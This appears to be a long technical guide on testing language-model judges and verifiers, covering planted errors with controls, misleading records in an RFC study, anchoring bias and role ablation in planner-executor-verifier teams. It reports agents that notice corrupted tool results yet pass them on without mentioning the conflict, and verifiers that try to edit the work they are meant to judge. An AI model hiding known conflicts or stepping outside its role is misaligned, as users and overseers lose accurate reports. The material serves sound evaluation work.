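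Some edits are hard even for models. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free library that generates tests for judges. It can reverse the correct verdict, change only the layout, paraphrase a text, lengthen or shorten it, repeat it exactly, write new texts for each mark on a scale, or edit an agent's transcript so that it breaks or follows the rules. On three benchmarks, reviewers accepted the generated items unchanged. On the fourth, which needed transcripts with violations, they had to correct 14 of 16, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. The medical benchmark in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) has every planted error checked by a program, a language model and a clinician.

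Each planted error also needs a correct counterpart, since a judge may reject a faulty answer for a reason unrelated to the fault. The unedited original can serve. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a planted error counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and did not flag the same step unaltered. Four judges labelled at most about a third of 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, as errors by this standard. Ghafouri added 60 runs with harmless edits, for instance with fields in a different order, to see whether judges react to editing as such. A company can also write a control in which the suspicious feature is correct. (Answers based on a replaced document need matched items of their own.)

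### Labels and held-back cases

A program can label answers when the right result is a fixed value, such as a number, but its labels cover only what it checks. The clinical benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. She therefore counted a run as correct only if it passed both the original grader and a stricter program that checked each step.

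People miss faults too, so two people should label each leave answer separately and then discuss their disagreements. In the blind labelling by Zhang and colleagues, the two reviewers disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of them one had found a real defect that the other had missed. A single reader will label some bad answers as good, and the test will mark a judge wrong for rejecting them.

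Before the developers adjust the judge's prompt, they should set aside part of the labelled set for the final test. Each time they change the prompt after seeing the judge's mistakes, its score on those items becomes a worse guide to how it will do on new ones. All versions of one answer, including those with planted errors and the controls, should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the developers will be adjusting the prompt on near-copies of items in the final test.

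Choosing hard cases from the candidates' mistakes is also risky. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made one hard set from items that at least one of their seven judges got wrong. A judge whose answers were not used in the selection would have an unfair advantage on that set. They built a second hard set without using the judges' mistakes.

### Errors by type of fault

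REFLECT shows how much an average can hide. Each judge marked the original and the faulty version separately, and it succeeded only if it gave the original the higher mark. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the 14 judges:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
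| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

The best scores were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. A tie counts as a failure, and ties are likely when a judge marks from 1 to 5, so these scores don't mean that the judges did no better than chance. Llama presumably scored zero because it nearly always gave both versions the same mark. A tie may be reasonable if one altered step makes little difference to a long run. The scores measure how sensitive a judge's marks are to a fault, which is different from its false-accept rate.

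GPT-5.4's success rate depended on the type of fault. It succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs with a wrong choice of tool, but on only 37% of the pairs in which the agent cited the wrong source or stated a fact found in no source. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on this second group, at 52%. Checking claims against sources is the leave verifier's main task, so these low scores are a problem for the company.

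Wang and colleagues conclude that models built for agentic work and coding may suit this kind of judging, but they base this on one model, GPT-5.3-codex, which came first on both tool use and reports. Four other models beat it on reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, came first on reasoning and almost matched GPT-5.3-codex on reports. Price didn't reliably predict performance either, as the cheaper GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5.4 on reports. The only clear pattern was that small and older models did very badly.

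How the judge marked the work mattered as much as which model was used. With a rubric, which asks for separate marks on several named qualities, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it marked a single step instead of the whole run. On reports, the rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it marked single passages. Some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the whole text. A judge that marks every step in practice also has many more chances to raise a false alarm, and these success rates don't include false alarms.

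In this comparison, the rubric itself helped all four judges on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 23.2% to 56.9% on single passages. The results on reasoning were mixed. The rubric raised GPT-5.4 from 22.9% to 37.1% on whole runs but made almost no difference on single steps, and it lowered Qwen3-32B from 34.3% to 21.4% on single steps. Some of the gains may come from arithmetic, since an average of several marks produces fewer ties than one whole number. Telling the judge to reason before marking helped mainly the stronger judges, and mainly on reports.

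Success rates fell when a judge had to give the original the highest mark in a group with four to seven faulty versions, as it would when picking the best of several candidates. The drop is partly due to the task itself, because the judge fails if it marks even one faulty version too high.

The test should report accuracy on omissions separately, because a company worried about missing supplements could easily pick the wrong judge from the overall score. Li and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers in which the worse one stated a false fact, reversed an argument, made an excessive claim or omitted a qualification. On the hard set made from the judges' failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, at 89.7%, but it chose correctly in only 59.2% of the omission pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall and 70.5% on omissions. On the independent hard set, the two judges best at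 omissions were among the bottom three overall.

Rankings of judges also change from one task to another. Dev and colleagues ran their library on four benchmarks:

- FORTRESS, on misuse that threatens national security or public safety
- HarmBench, on harmful content
- PERSUADE, on student essays marked from 1 to 6
- AgentHarm, on agents that receive harmful tasks

The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.5 replacing Sonnet on AgentHarm. The researchers measured how much each judge's score varied between kinds of edit. On PERSUADE, Gemini was the steadiest judge, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, and Claude was the least steady, with 17.2. On HarmBench, Claude was the steadiest, with 11.1, and Gemini the least steady, with 17.2.

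Each benchmark had only 10 to 16 source items, so a few verdicts could produce such a reversal. It is a reason for caution but weak evidence. Claude was the steadiest on HarmBench and also had the lowest average score there.

Dev and colleagues also report that layout changes lowered scores more than paraphrasing did. On PERSUADE, the average score was between 35% and 52.5% in the three layout tests, but it was only 37.5% even when the judges received exact repeats, so the layout may have had little effect. Every test should therefore include the unedited original.

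The AgentHarm results are a better argument for separate error rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81% accurate, but Claude missed 5 of 16 transcripts with a violation and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 without one, while Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A judge detects planted errors at the same rate as natural ones only if the two are equally hard to detect. Planted errors can be too easy, because an edited passage may not fit the text around it, or too hard, if the planter was told to make them subtle. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that real students' mathematical reasoning was substantially harder to judge than synthetic solutions. The difference may be smaller when the real outputs also come from a model, rather than from humans as in that study.

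When Li and colleagues had a second model write the flawed answers, the judges' scores changed, but their ranking stayed much the same for several kinds of error, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing judges on a type of error than for estimating how many errors a judge will miss in use.

For simple tasks, one can directly measure how closely planted errors resemble a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplications that a model had got wrong and cut each off just before the first wrong step. The researchers then drew 10,000 planted errors for each, and these nearly always included the model's own error. Yet training on the planted errors failed to teach models to correct themselves, so results may not carry over from planted errors to natural ones even when their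 content closely matches. The experiment tested training rather than judging, and the method would hardly work for free text, where two versions of the same misreading rarely use the same words.

The company should test the judge on both planted and real errors and report the rates separately. If the rates agree within a type of fault, planted errors are a reasonable substitute where real ones are scarce. If they disagree, the company should rely on the rate for real errors and find out why the two differ.

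### An invented test set

Suppose the company tests one candidate verifier on 40 real bad answers, 80 answers with planted errors and 80 matched controls. All the numbers are invented:

| Type of fault | Real bad answers accepted | Planted errors accepted | Controls rejected | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 0 of 4 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.90 |
| Missing rule | 11 of 18 (61%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.45 |
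| Misread rule | 5 of 12 (42%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.60 |
| Exception wrongly applied | 3 of 6 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.05 |
| All | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 25 of 80 (31%) | 15 of 80 (19%) | 0.50 |

$\Delta$ is the share of planted errors the judge rejects minus the share of controls it rejects. For the missing rule, $\Delta$ is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45.

The verifier rejects half of the planted errors that wrongly apply an exception, in which the answer grants the extra weeks for twins to an employee with one child. It rejects almost as many of the controls, in which the employee does have twins, so it apparently reacts to the extra weeks without checking whether the condition holds. Without the controls, the company would have credited it with catching ten errors.

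The false-accept rate is 31% on planted errors and 47.5% on real ones. Part of the gap comes from the mix, since the planted set has equal numbers of each fault and the real set consists largely of missing and misread rules. If $w_f$ is the share of fault $f$ among the real bad answers and $m_f$ is the false-accept rate on planted errors of that type, the rate adjusted for the mix is

$$\sum_f w_f m_f = \frac{4 \times 0.05 + 18 \times 0.40 + 12 \times 0.30 + 6 \times 0.50}{40} = 35\%$$

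The mix of error types explains 4 of the 16 points. The other 12 or so come from differences within the types, mostly among answers that leave out a rule. The verifier accepts 61% of these when the error is real and 40% when it is planted. With only 18 real and 20 planted cases, this difference could still be chance, and the number of cases each row needs has to be calculated separately. But someone should read the 11 real answers that the verifier accepted. Perhaps the planter always left out a whole supplement, while the executor tends to mention the supplement but leave out one of its conditions. If so, the company would plant errors that leave out a condition, revise the prompt, and run the new version once on the answers it has held back.

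## Testing a judge with incomplete or misleading records

The invented test gives the verifier correct passages to check answers against. In use, a verifier may also get a record, such as a status list, a log or a note about the output it reviews, and that record may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the company keeps a register of which leave policy replaced which, but nobody entered a new French policy that took effect in January. The executor cites the old policy in its answer. The verifier receives that answer, the text of both policies and a register line that lists the old one as in force.

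A verifier that compares the two policies can still notice the mistake. If it follows the register instead, it does no better than a program that rejects any answer citing a policy the register lists as replaced. The register can even make the verifier worse, because without it the verifier might have compared the policies and found the mistake.

### One item, step by step

Shah, Kakade and Patel measured this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using technical standards for the internet called RFCs (Requests for Comments). The publisher of RFCs keeps an index of which one replaced which. They drew 48 replacements from the index and used it as the answer key, so nobody had to label anything.

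One of the replacements concerns the use of IPv6, a system of internet addresses, in mobile networks. RFC 6312 came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later with the same title and the same abstract. The question is which document specifies the topic as of a given date. Each replacement yields three ready-made answers, and a fourth comes from a different pair of documents:

| Item | The answer cites | Right verdict | A judge fails it if it |
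|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312, for a date after its replacement | Reject | Misses the replacement |
| Control | RFC 6342, for the same date | Accept | Objects to current documents |
| Date control | RFC 6312, for a date before its replacement | Accept | Rejects old documents whatever the date |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Accept | Rejects any document with a newer neighbour |

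The judge sees the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers deleted any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the judge has to infer it. They then varied only the record:

1. The judge gets no record.
2. It gets a line from the correct record, giving the cited document's status on the date in question.
3. It gets a line from a damaged record, from which the researchers had removed half of the 48 links at random. If the link is missing, the line reads "in force".

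The 24 faults whose links the researchers removed are called gap faults. A lookup in the damaged record catches the other 24 faults but none of the gap faults.

The judge returns a verdict and a list of findings, each with a reason from a fixed list, such as "superseded" or "content error". A fault counts as caught only if the judge identifies the cited document as superseded. Given both texts but no record, Claude Opus 4.5 raised some objection to 19 of the 48 controls, which were correct answers, but never claimed that the cited document was out of date. If any objection had counted, the judge would have seemed to have a serious problem telling whether documents were out of date.

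In a pilot run, the date controls revealed a problem with Qwen 2.5 32B's judgments. The model caught 42 of the 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, evidently because it was rejecting old documents without comparing dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

### What the damaged record did

With the correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A lookup catches all 48 as well, so this result reveals little about the judges. The damaged record does separate a judge from a lookup:

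| Judge | Gap faults caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Gap faults caught with the damaged record (of 24) | All faults caught from the texts alone (of 48) | All faults caught with the damaged record (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 46 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Lookup | n/a | 0 | n/a | 24 |

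No judge that missed a gap fault without the record caught it with the record. Over all 48 faults, every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. Gemini caught one more fault than the lookup, and Gemma caught one fewer.

The judges usually accepted these answers without comment. All 23 of Gemini's misses and all 15 of GPT-5.5's came with no finding, so a developer reading the verdicts would have seen no sign of a problem. The reply format might have been the cause, since its list of reasons had no entry for a record that conflicts with the texts. Shah and colleagues added one in a later run. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 gap faults, but the other three judges each used it on three at most.

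The pattern held when the researchers removed a different random half of the links. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. The two halves shared 12 links, so this is only partly new evidence. In the pilot, which used a different set of 12 gap faults, Claude lost only one catch. A set of this size is large enough to detect that a record harms a judge, but not to determine which judge it harms least.

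### Rewording the record or warning about it

The researchers then changed how the damaged record looked while keeping its content. They replaced "in force" with "no replacement recorded", or labelled the line an unverified note from an automated tagger, or added a warning that the record omits some replacements. Each cell gives the gap faults caught (of 24), followed by the decoys wrongly rejected (of 48):

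| The judge sees both texts and | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| "In force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| An unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| "In force" and the warning | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

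"No replacement recorded" is true even for a gap fault, yet the judges missed most of the faults they had caught from the texts. A record can therefore mislead a judge by leaving something out. The note and the warning restored most or all of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but Gemma barely recovered. Claude had lost so few catches that its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

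The false alarms also returned. The record was right about every decoy, so Shah and colleagues argue that the judges went back to the texts and did not weigh the two sources. This argument is not conclusive, because the line reads "in force" for both gap faults and decoys, and a judge that sensibly trusted the line less would also reject more decoys. Some of the rejections are also defensible. All four judges objected to RFC 6810, which specifies an internet routing protocol, because RFC 8210 specifies a newer version. The index treats RFC 8210 as an update, but a reader might well prefer it.

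A program could instead do the lookup while the judge sees only the texts, and an answer would be rejected if either flagged it. The lookup would catch the 24 faults still in the record, and the gap faults caught by the judge would bring the total to 47 of 48 for Gemini and GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 37 for Gemma. When the judges were shown the damaged record with the warning, Gemini caught 46, GPT-5.5 47, Claude 41 and Gemma 29. The separate lookup does about as well for three judges and much better for Gemma, but Gemma would then reject six decoys instead of one.

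### How complete a record has to be

Half of the links is a lot to lose. If a share $u$ of all replacements is missing from a record, a judge that sees it will catch a share of

$$(1-u)\,c_{\text{kept}} + u\,c_{\text{gap}}$$

where $c_{\text{kept}}$ is its catch rate on faults still in the record and $c_{\text{gap}}$ is its catch rate on gap faults. The record starts to cost catches when this falls below the catch rate from the texts alone, $c_{\text{texts}}$, which happens at

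$$u^* = \frac{c_{\text{kept}} - c_{\text{texts}}}{c_{\text{kept}} - c_{\text{gap}}}$$

For GPT-5.5, $c_{\text{kept}}$ is 24/24, $c_{\text{gap}}$ is 9/24 and $c_{\text{texts}}$ is 46/48, so $u^*$ is about 7%. The same calculation gives 11% for Gemini, 33% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. An incomplete record is more likely to hurt a model that reads documents well, while a weaker reader may benefit from the record even if a quarter of the links are missing. These figures are rough because each rests on 24 to 48 items, and they ignore false alarms, which the record reduced.

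### Limits of the RFC study

The study can't show why the judges followed the record. They may have reasonably trusted it because the prompt called it an "amendment record lookup" and gave no hint of gaps. The line may also have influenced them more than the abstracts did because it was short, explicit and close to the end of the prompt, or they may have treated it as part of the question. The note and the warning worked with three judges even though the line stayed just as short and prominent, which supports trust as the explanation. But the researchers tried only one wording of each and did not move the line.

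All the items come from one collection and contain one kind of error, which is citing a document that another has entirely replaced. A company's policies are more likely to change one clause at a time. The judges saw abstracts instead of full documents. The researchers also removed links at random, whereas a real register is probably missing recent changes or changes from one office.

RFCs also make the task easy, because a replacement often repeats the old title and much of the old abstract. In 15 of the 48 replacements, the title had changed noticeably. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught only 2. If the French leave policy is replaced by a chapter of a "Family Charter", the verifier may miss the connection even without a misleading register.

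The paper's seven-model results mentioned in the discussion of retrievers come from an appendix on Indian rooftop solar rules. People who checked the appendix's AI-built answer key disagreed with its outcome on 18 of 60 candidate cases. The researchers dropped those cases, but the key still failed their quality checks, and they use none of these results as evidence for their main findings.

### Earlier scores, strong claims and official sources

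Judges also respond to other material that should not decide the verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examines how judges respond to an earlier score. Eight models marked 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about quality.

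Seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average when they saw an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. All the earlier scores were failing, so it is unknown whether a high score would raise marks.

A second experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. The researchers also attached a false earlier label to messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the label, but it switched to the false label on 17 of them when it was shown. A company that has rejected answers judged again should therefore leave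 the first verdict out of the prompt.

Telling the judge to disregard the earlier result worked on the compliance labels, where accuracy with that instruction was 74.4% whether or not the false label was present. It failed on the one text where the researchers tested it with numerical scores. GPT-4.1's average mark fell by 0.43 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it. The RFC warning was different because it identified a specific, real defect in the record, and the judge could consult the texts instead.

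A real and relevant citation can also mislead a judge. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) pairs a careful claim with an overstated version and attaches the same passage to both. If, according to the passage, part-time staff *may* qualify for extra leave, the overstated version might be that they *will* get it. When asked in general terms whether the passage supported the claim, four judges failed to score the careful claim higher in 47.2% of 198 pairs. When they were asked whether the passage justified the strength of the claim, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. Asking the leave verifier the second question would mean changing one line of its prompt.

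According to Shah and colleagues' summary, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that models relied too heavily on false legal sources that looked authoritative, and that larger models appeared more susceptible. A company therefore can't count on a larger model to catch a mistake in an official-looking policy note.

Models may also check some kinds of signal more than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) had eleven model configurations look for security flaws in code, using true or false results from a program-analysis tool. Over 16,572 audits, the models accepted false assurances but checked false alarms. This would fit the RFC results, where "in force" is an assurance that gives a judge no reason to look further. Moving verification into a separate step made one of two models rely less on the tool while still benefiting from its true results.

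A model may notice a conflict and not report it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with tools whose results had been deliberately corrupted, and the models adopted corrupted web search results 68% of the time. In their reasoning, the models sometimes questioned a result or even gave the correct answer, but they still passed the corrupted result to the user and rarely mentioned the conflict. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but a verifier that accepts an executor's claim of success would make a similar mistake.

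### Wrong reference answers that judges ignore

Some evidence points the other way. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, an answer and a reference answer, and told them to grade by the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one, so the judges should have marked an answer correct if it matched the wrong reference. For example, they changed the reference answer to a question about goalkeepers from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer.

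Many judges relied on what they had learned in training instead of the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, when the reference was wrong. The typical mistake was to reject an answer that matched the wrong reference. The study counts this as an error because the judge was instructed to follow the reference. A company whose reference answers contain mistakes might welcome this behavior, but it couldn't tell when the judge was ignoring a correct reference.

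Several differences may explain why judges ignored these references but followed the RFC record:

- **Prior knowledge.** When the wrong reference matched the judge's own belief, the problem almost disappeared. It was also small for facts that change quickly. Few models will have a firm belief about whether RFC 6312 is still in force, and none will know a company's internal policies.
- **Plausibility.** Random swaps often gave absurd references, and judges ignored those more than plausible ones. "In force" is never absurd.
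- **The age of the judges.** GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the question sets, so it nearly always followed the wrong reference. If newer models stick more closely to what they are given, they will be better at applying a correct reference and worse at resisting a wrong one.

The swapped reference also marked a wrong answer as correct, but the judges rejected that answer, so a general preference for assurances can't fully explain the results. No study has varied prior knowledge, plausibility and the form of the signal together, so how much each matters is unknown. Prior knowledge is probably the most relevant of the three to the leave system, and it suggests that the verifier will follow a mistaken register.

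### Which inputs help a judge

Withholding all supporting material from a judge would be a poor way to deal with misleading records. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw on seven public datasets. In one example, an assistant replied that its retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The reply sounds cautious, and in three runs a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

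A more expensive model did not make up for the missing source document. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 on 1,100 human-labeled claims without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Other inputs were less useful, and some did harm. On 632 sentences from news summaries, Kumar and colleagues compared the original article with a good summary written by a person:

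| Besides the summary under review, the judge sees | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. A good summary can include points that the reference leaves out, and the judge apparently mistook these for unsupported claims. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the source material and 0.919 with the reference answer. The company could use reference answers when testing replies about the number of weeks, but should be wary of them for broad questions, such as how to prepare for a long absence.

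Several smaller changes had measurable effects on questions answered from retrieved passages:

- A passage from an unrelated question made the judge flag more of everything. False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. The right source lowered them to 7.5.
- Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents cost only 2 to 5 points of recall.
- The three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, gave 98% of the recall of the full source, with slightly more false alarms.
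- Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer and cost half a point of recall.

These four results depend on a small language model that decided whether a judge's complaint referred to an error that people had marked. In a related comparison, by this method, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. By a stricter method, based on quoted words, the share fell from 95% to 92%. The balanced accuracies for the 1,100 claims don't depend on this matching, because each verdict is compared directly with a label.

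Missing material does more damage when a system acts on the judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program could check. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. The revised responses met 70% when the models used comments from a judge that was given only the responses, and 87% when the models were simply asked to revise. With the judge's comments, the models fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that had been met. In a more realistic version with 300 responses, the judge was given the user's request without the detailed requirements, and the pass rate still fell by 8 points. The loss was less clear on factual questions, where comments from a judge without the source lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, but a simple request to revise also lowered it, to 74%.

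The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Of those, 32 met the numerical target the researchers had set, 28 fell short, 18 met a condition they had set for failure, and 3 were clearly reversed. The results went in the predicted direction in 50 cases. Most of the broad contrasts held, such as the one between judges with and without the source. The predictions that failed most consistently were attempts to calculate from information theory how much a source would help on a particular question. Even the finding about the closest 11% of the text missed its target, because of the extra false alarms. The company can use these results to choose which inputs to try, but it has to measure the size of each effect on its own answers.

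### A test with three versions of the record

The company can run the RFC design on its own policies:

1. Collect 40 replacements that someone has confirmed by reading the documents. The register can't serve as the answer key if it may have gaps.
2. For each one, write a fault, a control and a date control, and add a decoy from a policy that the company amended but did not replace.
3. Prepare three prompts that differ only in the register line: none, a correct one, and one from a copy with half of the replacements removed. If the real register tends to lack recent changes, remove recent ones.
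4. Run the verifier on all three versions, which takes 40 × 4 × 3 = 480 calls, and run a lookup in both registers.
5. Count a fault as caught only if the verifier names the replacement, and count rejected correct answers separately.

The results might look like this (all numbers invented):

| | Verifier, no register | Verifier, correct register | Verifier, damaged register | Lookup, damaged register |
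|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missing from the damaged register, caught | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Other faults caught | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct answers rejected | 9 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The main comparison is between 15 and 4 on the same 20 faults. Only faults on which the outcome changed count as evidence. If the register made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability that all $n$ changes go the same way would then be

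$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

With 11 losses and no gains, $p$ is about 0.001. It would be 0.06 with five losses and 0.03 with six, so a set of 20 can detect only a large effect.

This verifier catches 24 of the 40 faults with the damaged register, four more than the lookup and five fewer than it catches from the policies alone. If the company runs the lookup as a separate program and shows the verifier only the policies, the lookup catches 20 faults and the verifier catches another 15, for a total of 35. However, the verifier then rejects 9 of the 120 correct answers instead of 1. The company can also use the same items to test warning the verifier that the register is incomplete, and keep the warning if the verifier then catches most of the 11 additional faults while rejecting fewer than nine correct answers.

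## Testing each role inside a working team of models

The tests so far give the verifier a finished answer and record its verdict. In a working system, the planner and executor affect what the verifier receives, and its objections affect what the executor does next. A verifier that judges saved answers well could still make the system worse, for example by returning good answers that the executor then spoils. Developers have three ways to measure what a role contributes:

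| Method | What changes | What a difference in results measures |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing roles | Permissions limit each model to its own job | How much the models were doing each other's jobs |
| Removing a role | One role disappears and the others keep their models | What the role adds with its current model |
| Role swap | One role gets a different model | How much the choice of model for that role matters |

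Removing an agent from a team and swapping its model can give very different results, because a role can be essential even if several models would fill it equally well. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing an agent lowered the team's success rate in 91% of the cases tested. Replacing an agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B raised the success rate in 46% of cases, and the typical effect of a swap was about half as large as that of a removal.

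### Enforcing roles by permissions

TeamBench, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, consists mostly of software repair, with some data and security work. In 161 of its 851 task templates, the critical rules appear only in the full requirements, so the executor can't learn them from the files. The permissions are:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Reads | No access | Reads |
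| Short brief | Reads | Reads | No access |
| Working files | No access | Reads and edits | Reads |
| Executor's test logs | No access | Writes | Reads |
| Commands | Can't run | Runs | Can't run |
| Messages to other roles | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Writes |

The verifier can't run the code or its tests, so it must rely on the executor's logs and its own reading. A verifier with a command line might do much better. A deterministic grader then scores the work by the share of checks it meets (the partial score) and passes it only if it meets them all.

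To measure the effect of enforcement, Kim and colleagues ran the same 25 tasks with enforced roles and with roles that existed only in the prompts. Teams with enforced roles passed 40.5% of runs and teams with prompt-only roles passed 42.7%, which is not a significant difference. The pass rates alone would not have shown that verifiers with prompt-only roles tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforcement.

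Enforcement stops the verifier from repairing the work it should judge. Without enforcement, removing the verifier also removes a second editor, so nobody can tell whether losing the judge or losing the editor changed the results. But enforcement did not make the models keep to their roles in general. Executors made their own plans more often (416 times, up from 261), and the average share of turns that broke a role's rules barely changed (6.2%, compared with 6.4%).

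Prompts alone do have some effect. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) studied a planner, an executor and a reviewer working on maths problems. When the researchers deleted the role instructions, the planner went from almost never stating a final answer to almost always stating one. The division of labour had depended on a single prohibition in the planner's prompt.

### Removing a role

Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five conditions:

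| Condition | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Solo | One agent that reads the requirements, edits the files and signs off |
| Restricted | One agent with the executor's permissions, which never sees the full requirements |
| Full team | Planner, executor and verifier |
| No planner | Executor and verifier |
| No verifier | Planner and executor |

The two single-agent conditions measure how much the hidden requirements matter. The researchers use them to calculate a "teamwork necessity index":

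$$\text{TNI} = \frac{S_{\text{team}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}{S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}$$

Here $S$ is the partial score, and the researchers exclude tasks on which the denominator is 0.05 or less. An index of 1 means the team recovers everything a single agent gains from reading the requirements. One task was to repair a program written in several languages, and only the requirements stated the correct file layout. The restricted agent scored 0.10 and the solo agent 0.45. The team scored 1.00, after the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build. The formula gives an index of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, but the paper prints 2.00.

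On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier from the full team raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points. The planner added 2.4 points, and the full team scored only 0.5 points higher than the solo agent, which could be chance. A verifier can do harm without touching the code. On one bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the executor wrote a reasonable patch, but the verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the executor overdid it and broke one of the original tests. The team scored 0.25 on this bug with the verifier and 0.33 without it.

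The 5.5 points apply to one model. In a separate comparison of 13 models on 90 tasks, seven passed fewer tasks without the verifier, five passed more and one passed the same number. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8% with the verifier and 33.3% without it, while GPT-5.4 passed 27.8% with it and 34.4% without it. *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalysed TeamBench runs by six models on 28 tasks, found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses also use different measures, and a verifier could raise the number of complete passes while lowering the average partial score if acting on its objections completes some pieces of work and damages others.

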